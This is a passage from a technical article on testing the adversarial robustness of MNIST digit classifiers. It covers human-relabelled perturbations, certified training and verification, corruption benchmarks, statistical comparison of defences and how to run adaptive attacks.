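| ABS | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ABS with rounded inputs | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, ℓ2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The two models that best resisted ordinary ℓ∞ attacks agreed with people on none of the images at ε = 0.3. All the defended models did worse than the undefended one.

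This comparison is weaker than it looks because only about 21 images at ε = 0.3 were successful, so the undefended model's 33% agreement with people represents about seven images. The comparison also depends heavily on which undefended model is used. In the 2019 paper, the undefended model agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images. The 2020 paper reports 80% and 33% for a ResNet-18, a standard deeper design, while the defended models' ℓ0 figures are the same in both papers. On the ℓ0 images, ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network agreed with people slightly more often than the 2019 undefended model did.

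A second experiment avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture against PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Even the network trained at ε = 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, yet it did worse than the undefended network on the images that people had relabelled at that budget. Training had therefore made it less responsive to real changes at ε = 0.3 without making it robust at that budget.

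### Why a large enough budget forces the error

For each digit there is a smallest change that makes people read it as another digit:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \text{ is a digit other than } O(x)\}$$

If a model gives the same answer for every image within a perturbation budget larger than ε\*(*x*), then by definition it gives that answer for at least one image that people read differently from *x*.

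A smaller budget avoids that error, but the model can still make the ordinary one of changing its answer when the digit has not changed. Moving a 1 three pixels to the side changes some pixels from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and everybody still reads a 1. Adding the grey bar is an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.4, so any ℓ∞ budget that covers the harmless shift also covers the bar.

Tramèr and his co-authors prove that finding a measure of distance that solves this problem is as hard as classifying the digits. If images of the same digit were always closer to each other than to images of any other digit, a perfect classifier would need only one example of each digit and could label a new image by picking the nearest example.

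The argument is sound for budgets above ε\*(*x*), but experiments are needed to find how often a budget exceeds this threshold on MNIST. In the labelling study, ε = 0.4 exceeded it for most digits and 0.3 for a minority. The study did not include images at 0.1. The threshold also differs between digits, and Jacobsen et al. found some pairs of digits much easier to convert than others, so one budget for the whole dataset will be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

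The argument does not imply any conflict below ε\*(*x*). A classifier that always agreed with people would keep its answer within that distance and change it when people did, so it would make neither error. The poor results of the network trained at 0.1 therefore show what PGD training does on MNIST, not how every robust model must behave.

### Why ordinary test scores miss it

These networks ignore faint strokes but still classify nearly all clean digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which a 7 with a pale grey bar hardly ever occurs. A network can therefore rely on features that happen to work for MNIST and that small changes cannot disturb. For example, the number of pixels above 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and it remains one when pixel values change by 0.4, although people do not recognise an 8 by its amount of ink.

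They illustrate this with an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. The first feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second feature is +1 or −1. It usually matches the label in the cleaned-up dataset but is almost unrelated to it in the wider world.

Suppose the second feature matches the label on 95% of images. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% robust accuracy for any ℓ∞ budget below 1, because no change within that budget can reverse the feature's sign. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the first feature's sign, and the true label with it. At a budget of 0.99, an attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong on every image it had classified correctly.

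More varied training images should make such shortcuts less useful. When Tramèr and his colleagues added random rotations and shifts to PGD training, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. High robust accuracy at large budgets also became harder to reach, as expected if those budgets are large enough to turn one digit into another. The networks trained at large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

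Another remedy is to train on the altered digits. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) tried this and found that human labels worked better than labels assigned by an algorithm. This makes the remedy labour-intensive, since a person has to look at each new training image.

### How a program proves that an answer cannot change

The simplest method of certification is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every pixel with a range. At ε = 0.3, a blank pixel becomes the range from 0 to 0.3 and solid ink becomes 0.7 to 1. If the inputs to a layer lie within *r* of a centre *c*, and the layer computes *Wx* + *b*, then

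$$Wc + b - |W|\,r \;\le\; Wx + b \;\le\; Wc + b + |W|\,r$$

where |*W*| holds the absolute values of the weights. Between these layers, a typical network applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and the program applies it to both ends of each range. At the last layer it checks whether the correct digit's score must exceed every other score.

Mao and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the output 2 − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂). The sum of the inputs lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and so does the output. This proves the output is never negative.

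Here the range is exact, but it becomes too wide when a network uses the same value twice. If a later layer added ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) back, the output would always be 2. IBP would treat the two copies as unrelated and give a range of 0 to 4. In a deep network, this extra width grows from layer to layer until the ranges overlap and the proof fails.

Exact solvers remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, starts with tighter bounds than IBP's. If these can't determine whether a digit is robust, it picks a ReLU whose input might be positive or negative and bounds each case separately. Each case is simpler, so its bounds are tighter. With unlimited time, this gives an answer for every digit, but each split can double the number of cases.

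Certified training makes the proofs easier. Instead of the loss on images that PGD finds, IBP training lowers an upper limit on the loss, calculated from the ranges, so the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. Newer methods mix the two. MTL-IBP, for instance, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

where α between 0 and 1 sets how much the proof counts.

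### The best certified accuracy at ε = 0.3

The highest published certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is 94.00%, which Kaulen and colleagues reached in 2026 with carefully tuned IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) came within two test images of that result with AD-CERT, which uses a PGD-trained network as the teacher for the network to be certified.

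| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, as published in 2021 | 97.67% | 93.10% |
| IBP, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| TAPS, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 98.56% | 93.95% |
| AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 98.52% | 94.00% |

Better tuning of the oldest method gained almost a full point, more than any newer method adds. Kaulen and his co-authors think this kind of training has probably reached its limit on MNIST at this budget. They also followed the common practice of tuning on the test set, which they call clearly problematic. Their CIFAR-10 results were worse when they tuned on separate images, so 94.00% is probably slightly too high as well.

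AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 94.64%, at most 0.66 points above its certified accuracy. The same method certified only 35.84% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, with 53.69% clean accuracy. MNIST therefore also makes certification at a useful level of accuracy look easier than it is.

The methods largely fail to certify the same digits. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks at ε = 0.3 and found 452 test digits that none of them could certify. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been practically none. Some of these may be digits that a change of 0.3 can turn into a different digit, and certifying those would be undesirable. Confirming this would require human labels.

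Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, so it can rise without the network becoming more robust. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) ran two verifiers on 300 digits at ε = 0.2. For one IBP-trained network, α,β-CROWN certified 81.67% and the new verifier 83.33%, while accuracy under PGD was 86.00%.

### What a certificate settles

No future attack within the budget can succeed on a certified digit, and gradient masking cannot have hidden anything from the proof.

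Most robustness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, which leaves a gap in the proofs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) measured the effect for one type of certificate. Allowing for rounding in the usual 32-bit format lowered the share of images certified by at most about a quarter of a percentage point on MNIST, but more than halved it on CIFAR-10. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method could not certify any images.

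Each certificate also covers only one image and one set of weights. A new digit requires another run of the verifier, which can prove that the network's answer is constant but not that it is correct. A good result for one network also does not carry over to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points in certified robustness across MNIST networks trained from different random seeds.

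The proof assumes that changes within the budget don't alter which digit a person sees. A certified model failed in Tramèr and colleagues' study because some changes within the budget did alter it. Zhang and colleagues had proved that their network was at least 87% accurate on MNIST at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, in line with the proof, but its label matched the one people gave on only 63%. On the 50 hand-made digits it matched on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

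The proof was correct throughout. People changed their reading of 37% of the images in the first set and 88% of those in the second, but the network hardly changed its answers.

### Choosing a budget that people would accept

These figures limit how robust an MNIST model should be. A model that always agreed with people would have to change its answer within the ε = 0.4 budget on at least 88% of the hand-edited digits, so its robust accuracy on them could not exceed 12%. A reported robust accuracy of 87% is therefore too high to be desirable. At ε = 0.3, the limit is 74% for the hand-edited images and 86% for the automatically generated ones by the strictest count.

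Both figures are below the 94% certified accuracy that the best networks now reach at ε = 0.3. If the digits in the study are typical, at least 8% of MNIST test digits, and perhaps 20%, have a certificate that covers an image most people would read as a different digit. The samples are small and the altered strokes are faint, so the exact share is uncertain. But further gains in certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 may make a model worse at reading digits once that accuracy passes some point between 80% and 90%.

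There is a strong case for a smaller budget. At ε = 0.1, a new stroke can be only a tenth as dark as ink, so few people would probably read it as part of the digit. But AD-CERT already reaches 98.53% certified accuracy at that budget, which leaves little room to compare defences. A tester who wants a harder test can keep ε = 0.3 but should have people check what the allowed changes do to the digits.

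Models that classify photographs have mostly avoided this problem because they resist only tiny changes to an image. The problem could appear if defences improve. Tramèr and colleagues point to CIFAR-10 defences that aim for robustness to changes of ε = 32/255, which is large enough to make some images resemble another class.

### Fog, stripes and brighter backgrounds

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested robustness without an attacker. Their dataset applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST test images, including blur, fog, rotation, stray lines and a brighter background. They chose these from 31 candidates and made each one strong enough to cause errors while leaving the digits readable. Many of the corruptions change some pixels by far more than 0.3, so a model's failure on MNIST-C does not refute a claim that it is robust to changes within that limit.

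| Test images | Ordinary network | PGD-trained, first design | PGD-trained, second design | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.22% | 98.40% | 98.45% | 98.99% |
| Brighter | 97.32% | 44.64% | 10.36% | 98.08% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% | 50.08% | 52.14% |
| Random black and white pixels | 95.20% | 57.47% | 55.72% | 97.10% |
| Inverted vertical stripe | 91.47% | 62.54% | 80.20% | 24.39% |
| Outlines only | 67.17% | 79.76% | 80.54% | 62.81% |
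| Average, with unaltered images | 91.21% | 80.06% | 78.86% | 82.46% |

The adversarially trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. On brighter digits, one of them did no better than guessing. Mu and Gilmer attribute this to thresholding, which is plausible given the cut-offs the networks learned. When the background rises above those cut-offs, blank pixels produce a signal that was absent in training. The same network can therefore fail to register a grey bar that turns a 1 into a 7 and also fail on a brighter background that wouldn't bother a human reader.

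Brightness, fog, random pixels and the stripe account for over four-fifths of the average gap between the ordinary network and the first PGD-trained one. The average gap is about 12 points across all the corruptions, but about 3 points across the other eleven. The networks also differed in design, so adversarial training may not be the only cause.

Mao and colleagues later tested networks of a single design on MNIST-C and got a more favourable result. Relative to each network's clean accuracy, certified training gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on most corruptions. Brightness was again the exception, and both certified and adversarially trained networks failed on it. The ranking by certified accuracy was a poor guide to the ranking on MNIST-C, so a tester who cares about everyday changes has to measure accuracy on them separately.

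Training on the corruptions does not replace such a test. When Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on all 31 raised it to 98.0%, but the network had then trained on every corruption in the test.

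## When two MNIST defences differ by a point or less

Suppose defence A has 90.6% accuracy under an attack on the 10,000 MNIST test images, and defence B has 90.0% under the same attack. Gaps of this size are common in published comparisons. A misclassifies 940 of the attacked images and B misclassifies 1,000, a difference of 60. Those two accuracies alone don't show whether A is the better defence.

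### Sampling error

The test images are a sample of the digits that people might write, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If a model classifies a share *p* of *n* independent images correctly, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±0.6 points on 10,000 images, ±1.9 on 1,000 and ±5.9 on 100. On the full test set, A's interval runs from 90.0% to 91.2% and B's from 89.4% to 90.6%. These intervals overlap, but that isn't enough to conclude that the gap could be chance, because separate intervals don't account for both defences being tested on the same digits.

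McNemar's test uses only the digits on which the two defences disagree. If *b* is the number of digits that only B gets wrong and *a* the number that only A gets wrong, then

$$z = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

If the defences were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. The same 60-digit lead can give very different values:

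| Digits only B gets wrong | Digits only A gets wrong | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 300 | 240 | 2.6 |
| 906 | 846 | 1.4 |

The last row is roughly what would happen if the two defences failed independently. But defences tend to fail on the same difficult digits, so the first two rows are more realistic. A reader cannot work out *a* and *b* from the accuracies, so the researchers have to publish them.

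Yadav and Bottou applied a one-sided version of this test to clean MNIST errors. They point out that four extra mistakes in 10,000 can be enough to call one classifier worse. This holds only if the better classifier gets right every image that the other gets right. Even then, the formula is slightly too lenient. If the two classifiers were equally good, four disagreements would all favour a given one 1 time in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. An exact calculation is safer with so few disagreements.

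Testing on fewer images weakens the comparison. If the first row's pattern held on 1,000 images, the defences would disagree on 10 digits, with one correct on 8 and the other on 2. A split at least that uneven happens by chance 11% of the time.

### Guidance on error bars

Much of the recent advice on error bars comes from language model evaluation, but the same arithmetic applies to any test scored right or wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of test items with every score. To compare two models, he recommends reporting the paired difference with its standard error.

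Miller also gives a formula for the number of test items needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, it reduces here to approximately

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where *d* is the share of images on which the two models disagree. For a gap of 0.6 points, a tester needs about 2,200 images if the defences disagree on 1% of them, and about 10,900 if they disagree on 5%. The MNIST test set is therefore too small to detect this gap reliably once the defences disagree on more than about 4.6% of the digits.

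*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains why a leaderboard cannot in general solve this with one error bar per model. The uncertainty in a comparison depends on how often the two models disagree, so it differs from pair to pair. Many researchers still omit error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating them.

These formulas also assume that the images are independent, but 48 Census employees wrote nearly half of the MNIST test set, about 104 digits each. If an attack works well on one person's handwriting, it may succeed on many of that person's digits. Miller recommends clustered standard errors when items are related in this way. On one reading test, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

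Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors on digits by the same Census employee would make the standard error for the half of the test set they wrote about 2.5 times as large as the formula for independent errors gives. Yadav and Bottou traced each test digit to its writer, so a tester can measure this effect.

### Training the same defence again

A *z* of 6.0 is strong evidence that network A is more accurate than network B under this attack, but weaker evidence that A's training method is better. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. With another seed, B's method might have produced a network with 90.6% accuracy.

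Several teams have measured this variation for adversarial training on photographs. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points in accuracy under 100-step PGD across five runs on CIFAR-10. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.74 points under ℓ∞ attack for two methods, each run four times.

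Later results fall in a similar range. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.7 points over three runs against attacks that could change only a few pixels.

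Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A measured value of 0.18 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.52. If the true value is 0.2, two runs of the same method will differ by 0.6 points or more only about 3% of the time. If it is 0.5, they will do so about 40% of the time, and a tester would need around 11 runs each of A and B to reliably detect a true 0.6-point difference.

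*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) retrained ordinary and robust networks on MNIST with five seeds each. The length of the adversarial changes varied less across seeds for a given image than across images for a given seed. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how much accuracy under attack varies between seeds.

Certified accuracy can vary far more than clean accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a standard deviation of 28.9 points in certified accuracy across ten small networks, tested on the first 100 test images at ε = 0.007. The standard deviation of their clean accuracy was only 0.057 points.

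The budget explains part of this spread. These networks had ordinary training, and their average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so in this range a slight difference in robustness becomes a large difference in certified accuracy. Some of the spread may also come from how hard the proofs were, because the verifier had a limit of five minutes per image. The choice of images does not explain the spread, since networks with more certificates on the first 50 images also had more on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 96.6%.

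The study compares its 28.9 points with the gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points. The comparison is loose because networks trained specifically for certification may vary much less. But the ten networks do show that robustness results can vary even when clean accuracy is stable.

Repeating training on MNIST takes little compute, especially with fewer training images. *Concave Certificates*, for example, reports a mean and standard deviation over ten runs on 1,000 training images in its one-step experiments. With ten runs, the standard error of the mean is about a third of the standard deviation between runs. But repeating runs doesn't correct for a weak attack. If a one-step attack misses adversarial examples in one run, it will probably miss them in the other nine, and the standard deviation can still be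 small.

A tester can also check the comparison by applying it where no true difference exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples from the same model. Similarly, on MNIST, a tester can train B's method twice and compare the two networks. If they also differ by about 60 digits, A's lead over B is unremarkable.

### Choosing the best result on the test set

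Researchers who train several networks may report only the best one. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, reporting the best run adds nearly 0.8 points to the accuracy, which is more than A's lead.

Saving checkpoints of a network during training and keeping the one with the best test score has a similar effect. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and any two give different results on 2% of the attacked digits. By chance alone, the best will score about 0.2 points above the average on 10,000 images and about 0.6 points above it on 1,000.

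Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy under attack adds a second bias. It favours checkpoints on which the attack happens to work badly, for example because of gradient masking. A better attack would remove that apparent gain. Researchers can avoid the first bias by setting aside some of the 60,000 training images for these choices. To reduce the second, they also need to use a different attack in the final test.

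### Decades of tests on the same digits

Researchers have been choosing methods by their scores on the same 10,000 MNIST test images since the 1990s. The dataset's makers prepared 60,000 test images but released only these. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000, which nobody could have used for tuning, and tested a range of classifiers on them without adversarial attacks.

| Classifier | Error on the official test set | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
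|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (*k* = 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every error rate rose slightly, but the ranking hardly changed. Only two classifiers in the table swapped places, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which had differed by four misclassified digits on the official test set. Yadav and Bottou conclude that overuse of the test set is a real problem but much less severe than people had feared.

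They attribute the stable ranking to pairing, since all the classifiers are tested on the same digits. In one of their examples, the first classifier gets 40 digits wrong that the second gets right, and the reverse happens on 10 digits. The conclusion that the first is worse would still hold after correcting for up to 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, correcting for only 50 experiments widens the interval around a single classifier's 2% error rate to ±0.5 points.

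Reusing the test set is therefore a minor concern when the paired difference is clear, at least on clean images. The recovered digits also provide a new test set for A and B. With 50,000 images, the interval at 90% accuracy narrows to about ±0.26 points.

Wrong labels are another possible source of error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten datasets. Correcting the labels did not change the models' rankings.

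MNIST probably has far fewer wrong labels than that average. The best classifier in the table gets only 24 test digits wrong by the official labels, and a good classifier would usually be marked wrong on a mislabelled digit. A and B would both be marked wrong on most of the mislabelled digits, and those digits cancel out in a paired test. Even if all 24 counted against B alone, A would still lead by 36. Label errors matter more when the lead is only a few digits.

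### A better attack can reverse the order

A larger test set reduces sampling error, but it can't correct for adversarial examples that the attack missed, which always make a defence look better than it is. Suppose the attack missed them for 3% of the digits with A and 1% with B. The true robust accuracies would then be 87.6% for A and 89.0% for B, so B would be the better defence. A test on a million digits would still put A ahead by about 0.6 points, with an interval of ±0.06 points around each figure.

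Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples can be enough to estimate a model's average behaviour, but not its worst-case behaviour. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

Small gaps between real MNIST defences have changed greatly under a better attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, retested nine MNIST defences at ε = 0.3. When these are ranked by originally reported accuracy, five neighbouring pairs are less than a point apart. For each pair, the table gives the first defence's lead in percentage points. The two Zhang entries are separate defences, and the Gowal network is older than the 2020 network in the earlier AutoAttack table.

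| Pair | Reported lead | Lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Atzmon (2019) over Zhang (2020) | 0.97 | −3.11 |
| Zhang (2020) over Zhang (2019) | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Zhang (2019) over Jang (2019) | 0.99 | 4.84 |
| Jang (2019) over Gowal (2019) | 0.73 | −4.84 |
| Mądry over Wong (2020) | 0.85 | 5.57 |

Under AutoAttack, the order reversed in two of the five pairs, and the lead changed by more than three points in four. Even if the stronger attack does not account for every change, sampling intervals of about half a point would not have shown that changes this large were possible.

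AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds too. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automatically built new combinations of attacks and ran them on 45 leading defences. For 29 of these, the new combinations produced a lower accuracy than the best previous attack.

A proof can sometimes establish which of two defences is more robust. If defence A's certified accuracy is higher than defence B's accuracy under attack, no later attack can put B ahead on those test images. For example, the TAPS network has a certified accuracy of 93.95% at ε = 0.3, while public attacks have already reduced the MNIST challenge network's accuracy to 88.00%.

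### Why a smaller drop can belong to the worse model

Even with a perfect attack and unlimited test images, ranking two models by accuracy drop can put the worse one first. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 85% to 80% under attack, and another's falls from 99% to 90%. The first has the smaller drop, 5 points against 9, but is less accurate both before and after the attack.

The drop leaves out the images that the model misclassifies without any attack:

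$$\text{error under attack} = \text{clean error} + \text{accuracy drop}$$

Adding the drop to the error on clean images gives the error under attack, which is 15% + 5% = 20% for the first model and 1% + 9% = 10% for the second. A model can therefore reduce its drop by misclassifying vulnerable images before the attack, without becoming more accurate under attack.

In the AutoAttack tests, the Gowal (2019) and Zhang (2019) networks both had 92.83% accuracy under attack. Their clean accuracies were 98.34% and 99.48%, so their drops were 5.51 and 6.65 points. Ranking them by smallest drop would put Gowal's network first, although it was no better under attack and made about three times as many errors on clean digits.

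Dividing attacked accuracy by clean accuracy can still favour the model that is less accurate under attack. A model that falls from 85% to 80% keeps 94% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 99% to 90% keeps only 91%. The drop is useful for comparing attacks on one fixed model, because the clean accuracy is the same each time.

When one model is better on clean images and another is better under attack, the choice depends on how often attacks happen. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and errors on attacked inputs are not very serious. Suppose one model has 99.5% clean accuracy and 88% under attack, while another has 97% and 91%. If all errors are equally serious, the second is better only when more than about 45% of the images are adversarial. The models' accuracy drops, 11.5 and 6 points, are not enough to calculate this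 threshold.

Researchers should report clean and attacked accuracy separately, for the same images and with the norm and budget stated. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, since one defence may lead at ε = 0.2 and another at 0.3. They advise counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack used. This gives one right or wrong result per image, which McNemar's test needs.

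For A and B, a useful report might look like this, with invented figures throughout:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (standard error) | 99.4% (0.08) | 98.5% (0.12) |
| Accuracy under all attacks, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 (standard error) | 90.6% (0.29) | 90.0% (0.30) |
| Attacked digits that only this defence gets wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Mean attacked accuracy over ten runs (standard deviation between runs) | 90.3% (0.4) | 90.1% (0.5) |

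The first three rows describe one network from each method, and network A is clearly more accurate than network B under these attacks. B would have looked better if we had compared only their drops, 8.8 points for A and 8.5 for B. The last row compares the methods over ten runs each. Method A's lead there is only 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.2, so it could easily be chance.

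## How to test a defence on MNIST so that the result can be relied on

Most of the work in testing a defence is attacking it, because error bars and repeated training runs can't make up for a weak attack. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues list the mistakes that had most often ruined earlier tests, with a check for each. They warn readers not to follow the list blindly. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, don't pass them all. A tester has to know which error each check is meant to catch, and whether the defence being tested could hide it.

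### Before the first attack

The first step is to state the threat model, which defines in advance which attacks count. If the claim is that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs larger changes may be worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim.

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a value secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the model. For a defence that rounds MNIST pixels, a new random cut-off for each image meets both conditions. A fixed secret cut-off fails the second, because an attacker could submit a digit in paler and paler grey and note when the model's answer changes.

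The guide rejects testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their study of ten detectors to show that some detectors failed even against them. They later regretted not making this purpose clear, and discourage others from citing the study to justify testing only against such attackers.

The second step is to choose a strong undefended baseline, with the same architecture as the defended network and equally careful training. This helps show when a gain doesn't come from the defence, as with the PCA defence, whose gain disappeared once both networks were convolutional. If the defence also includes changes that were not meant to add robustness, the tester should attack a network that has only those changes. If the attack fails on that network too, something other than the defence is blocking it.

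A new defence should be compared with earlier defences using their corrected accuracy. If a paper reported 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, the new defence has to beat 80%.

### Running a standard attack until nothing changes

The guide recommends starting with PGD for ℓ∞ budgets and the C&W attack for ℓ2 budgets. The tester then keeps doubling the number of steps until accuracy under attack stops falling. This reveals when a search ended too early, as the 40-step run did on Mądry and colleagues' network. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so there is no good reason to stop at 100 if accuracy is still falling.

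An attack that uses settings copied from experiments on photographs can be far too short for MNIST. If each step changes a pixel by 1/255, the attack needs 8 steps to reach the edge of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but 77 to reach the edge of an MNIST budget of ε = 0.3.

If a reported robust accuracy is higher than any defence could achieve, the attack used to measure it is faulty. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 11.35%, the share of ones in the test set. The 70% at ε = 0.7 that Mądry and colleagues cite exceeds this limit, as does Sabre's 93% at ε = 0.5. No model can withstand changes of 9 in the ℓ2 norm on a typical digit.

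A tester can check the limit on how much an attack may change each image by raising it step by step. Accuracy should never rise as the limit increases, and with no limit every attack should succeed on every image.

### Restarts, attacks without gradients and transfer attacks

PGD can miss an adversarial example if it starts in the wrong place. Carlini and colleagues report that ten random starting points have been enough in earlier work, although Mądry and colleagues used twenty.

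Gradient-free attacks catch gradient masking, but a tester needs both those that use the model's output probabilities, such as Square Attack, and those that use only its predicted label, such as the Boundary Attack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) describes a CIFAR-10 defence that raised the classifier's confidence in whichever label already had the highest probability. This cannot change any decision, so it cannot add robustness, but it made the loss almost flat, which hindered both PGD and Square Attack. An attack that used only the predicted label left the network with 66.6% accuracy, with or without the defence.

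On MNIST, attacks of the second kind are especially important because of the threshold filters that misled ℓ2 PGD in Tramèr and Boneh's tests.

The guide advises comparing attacks image by image. A gradient-free attack should succeed on very few digits where a gradient-based one fails, and those few are worth examining closely. Random noise provides an extra check that takes little compute. If a few hundred thousand random changes are tried on each of about a hundred digits, none should succeed on a digit where the main attack failed.

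The best source for a transfer attack is a network as similar to the defended one as possible, usually the same network without the defence, though an adversarially trained network also works well. The adversarial examples should fool the source network with high confidence, because such examples are more likely to fool the defended network too. If they lower the defended network's accuracy more than the white-box attack does, the white-box attack needs to be fixed.

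### Designing an attack for this defence

By 2020 most researchers knew that they had to attack their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. They then examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

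Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they did not choose the defences by outcome, and they published every evaluation they had started. The teams behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply.

The new attacks used existing techniques. Many of the original teams had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it. Tramèr and colleagues started with plain gradient descent through the whole defence, including any image processing, and added complications only when that failed. Their attacks ended up simpler than those in the original papers.

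An attack searches for an input that raises a number called the loss. A higher loss should always mean a more successful attack, but in several papers it did not. For example, an attack on a detector might add two scores, one for fooling the classifier and one for looking normal to the detector. An image that fools the classifier by a huge margin can then have the highest total even though the detector flags it, so even a perfect search would return a failed attack. One remedy is to pick a real image of another digit and alter the input until the network's inner layers respond to both in the same way. A detector that accepts the real image will then probably accept the altered one.

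Defences that use randomness need an extra check. The tester first fixes the random values and confirms that the attack succeeds, then gradually turns the randomness back on. If the attack fails even with the values fixed, something other than randomness is stopping it.

The adaptive attack has to come last. Athalye and colleagues compare it to the final evaluation on a test set. If the defence changes afterwards, the attacker has to start again with knowledge of the new version. Sabre's developers released several revised versions, and Carlini had to find a separate flaw in each.

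### Counting the failures and sharing the model

After several attacks, a tester should count a digit as lost if any of them succeeded. Write *c*ₐ(*x*ᵢ) = 1 if the model still classifies digit *i* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a} c_a(x_i)\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_a(x_i)$$

Many papers report accuracy under the single most successful attack. A fair figure for an attacker who may try several attacks counts a digit as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If two attacks each fool the model on 100 of 1,000 digits, with no digit in common, accuracy is 90% under either attack alone but 80% against an attacker who may try both.

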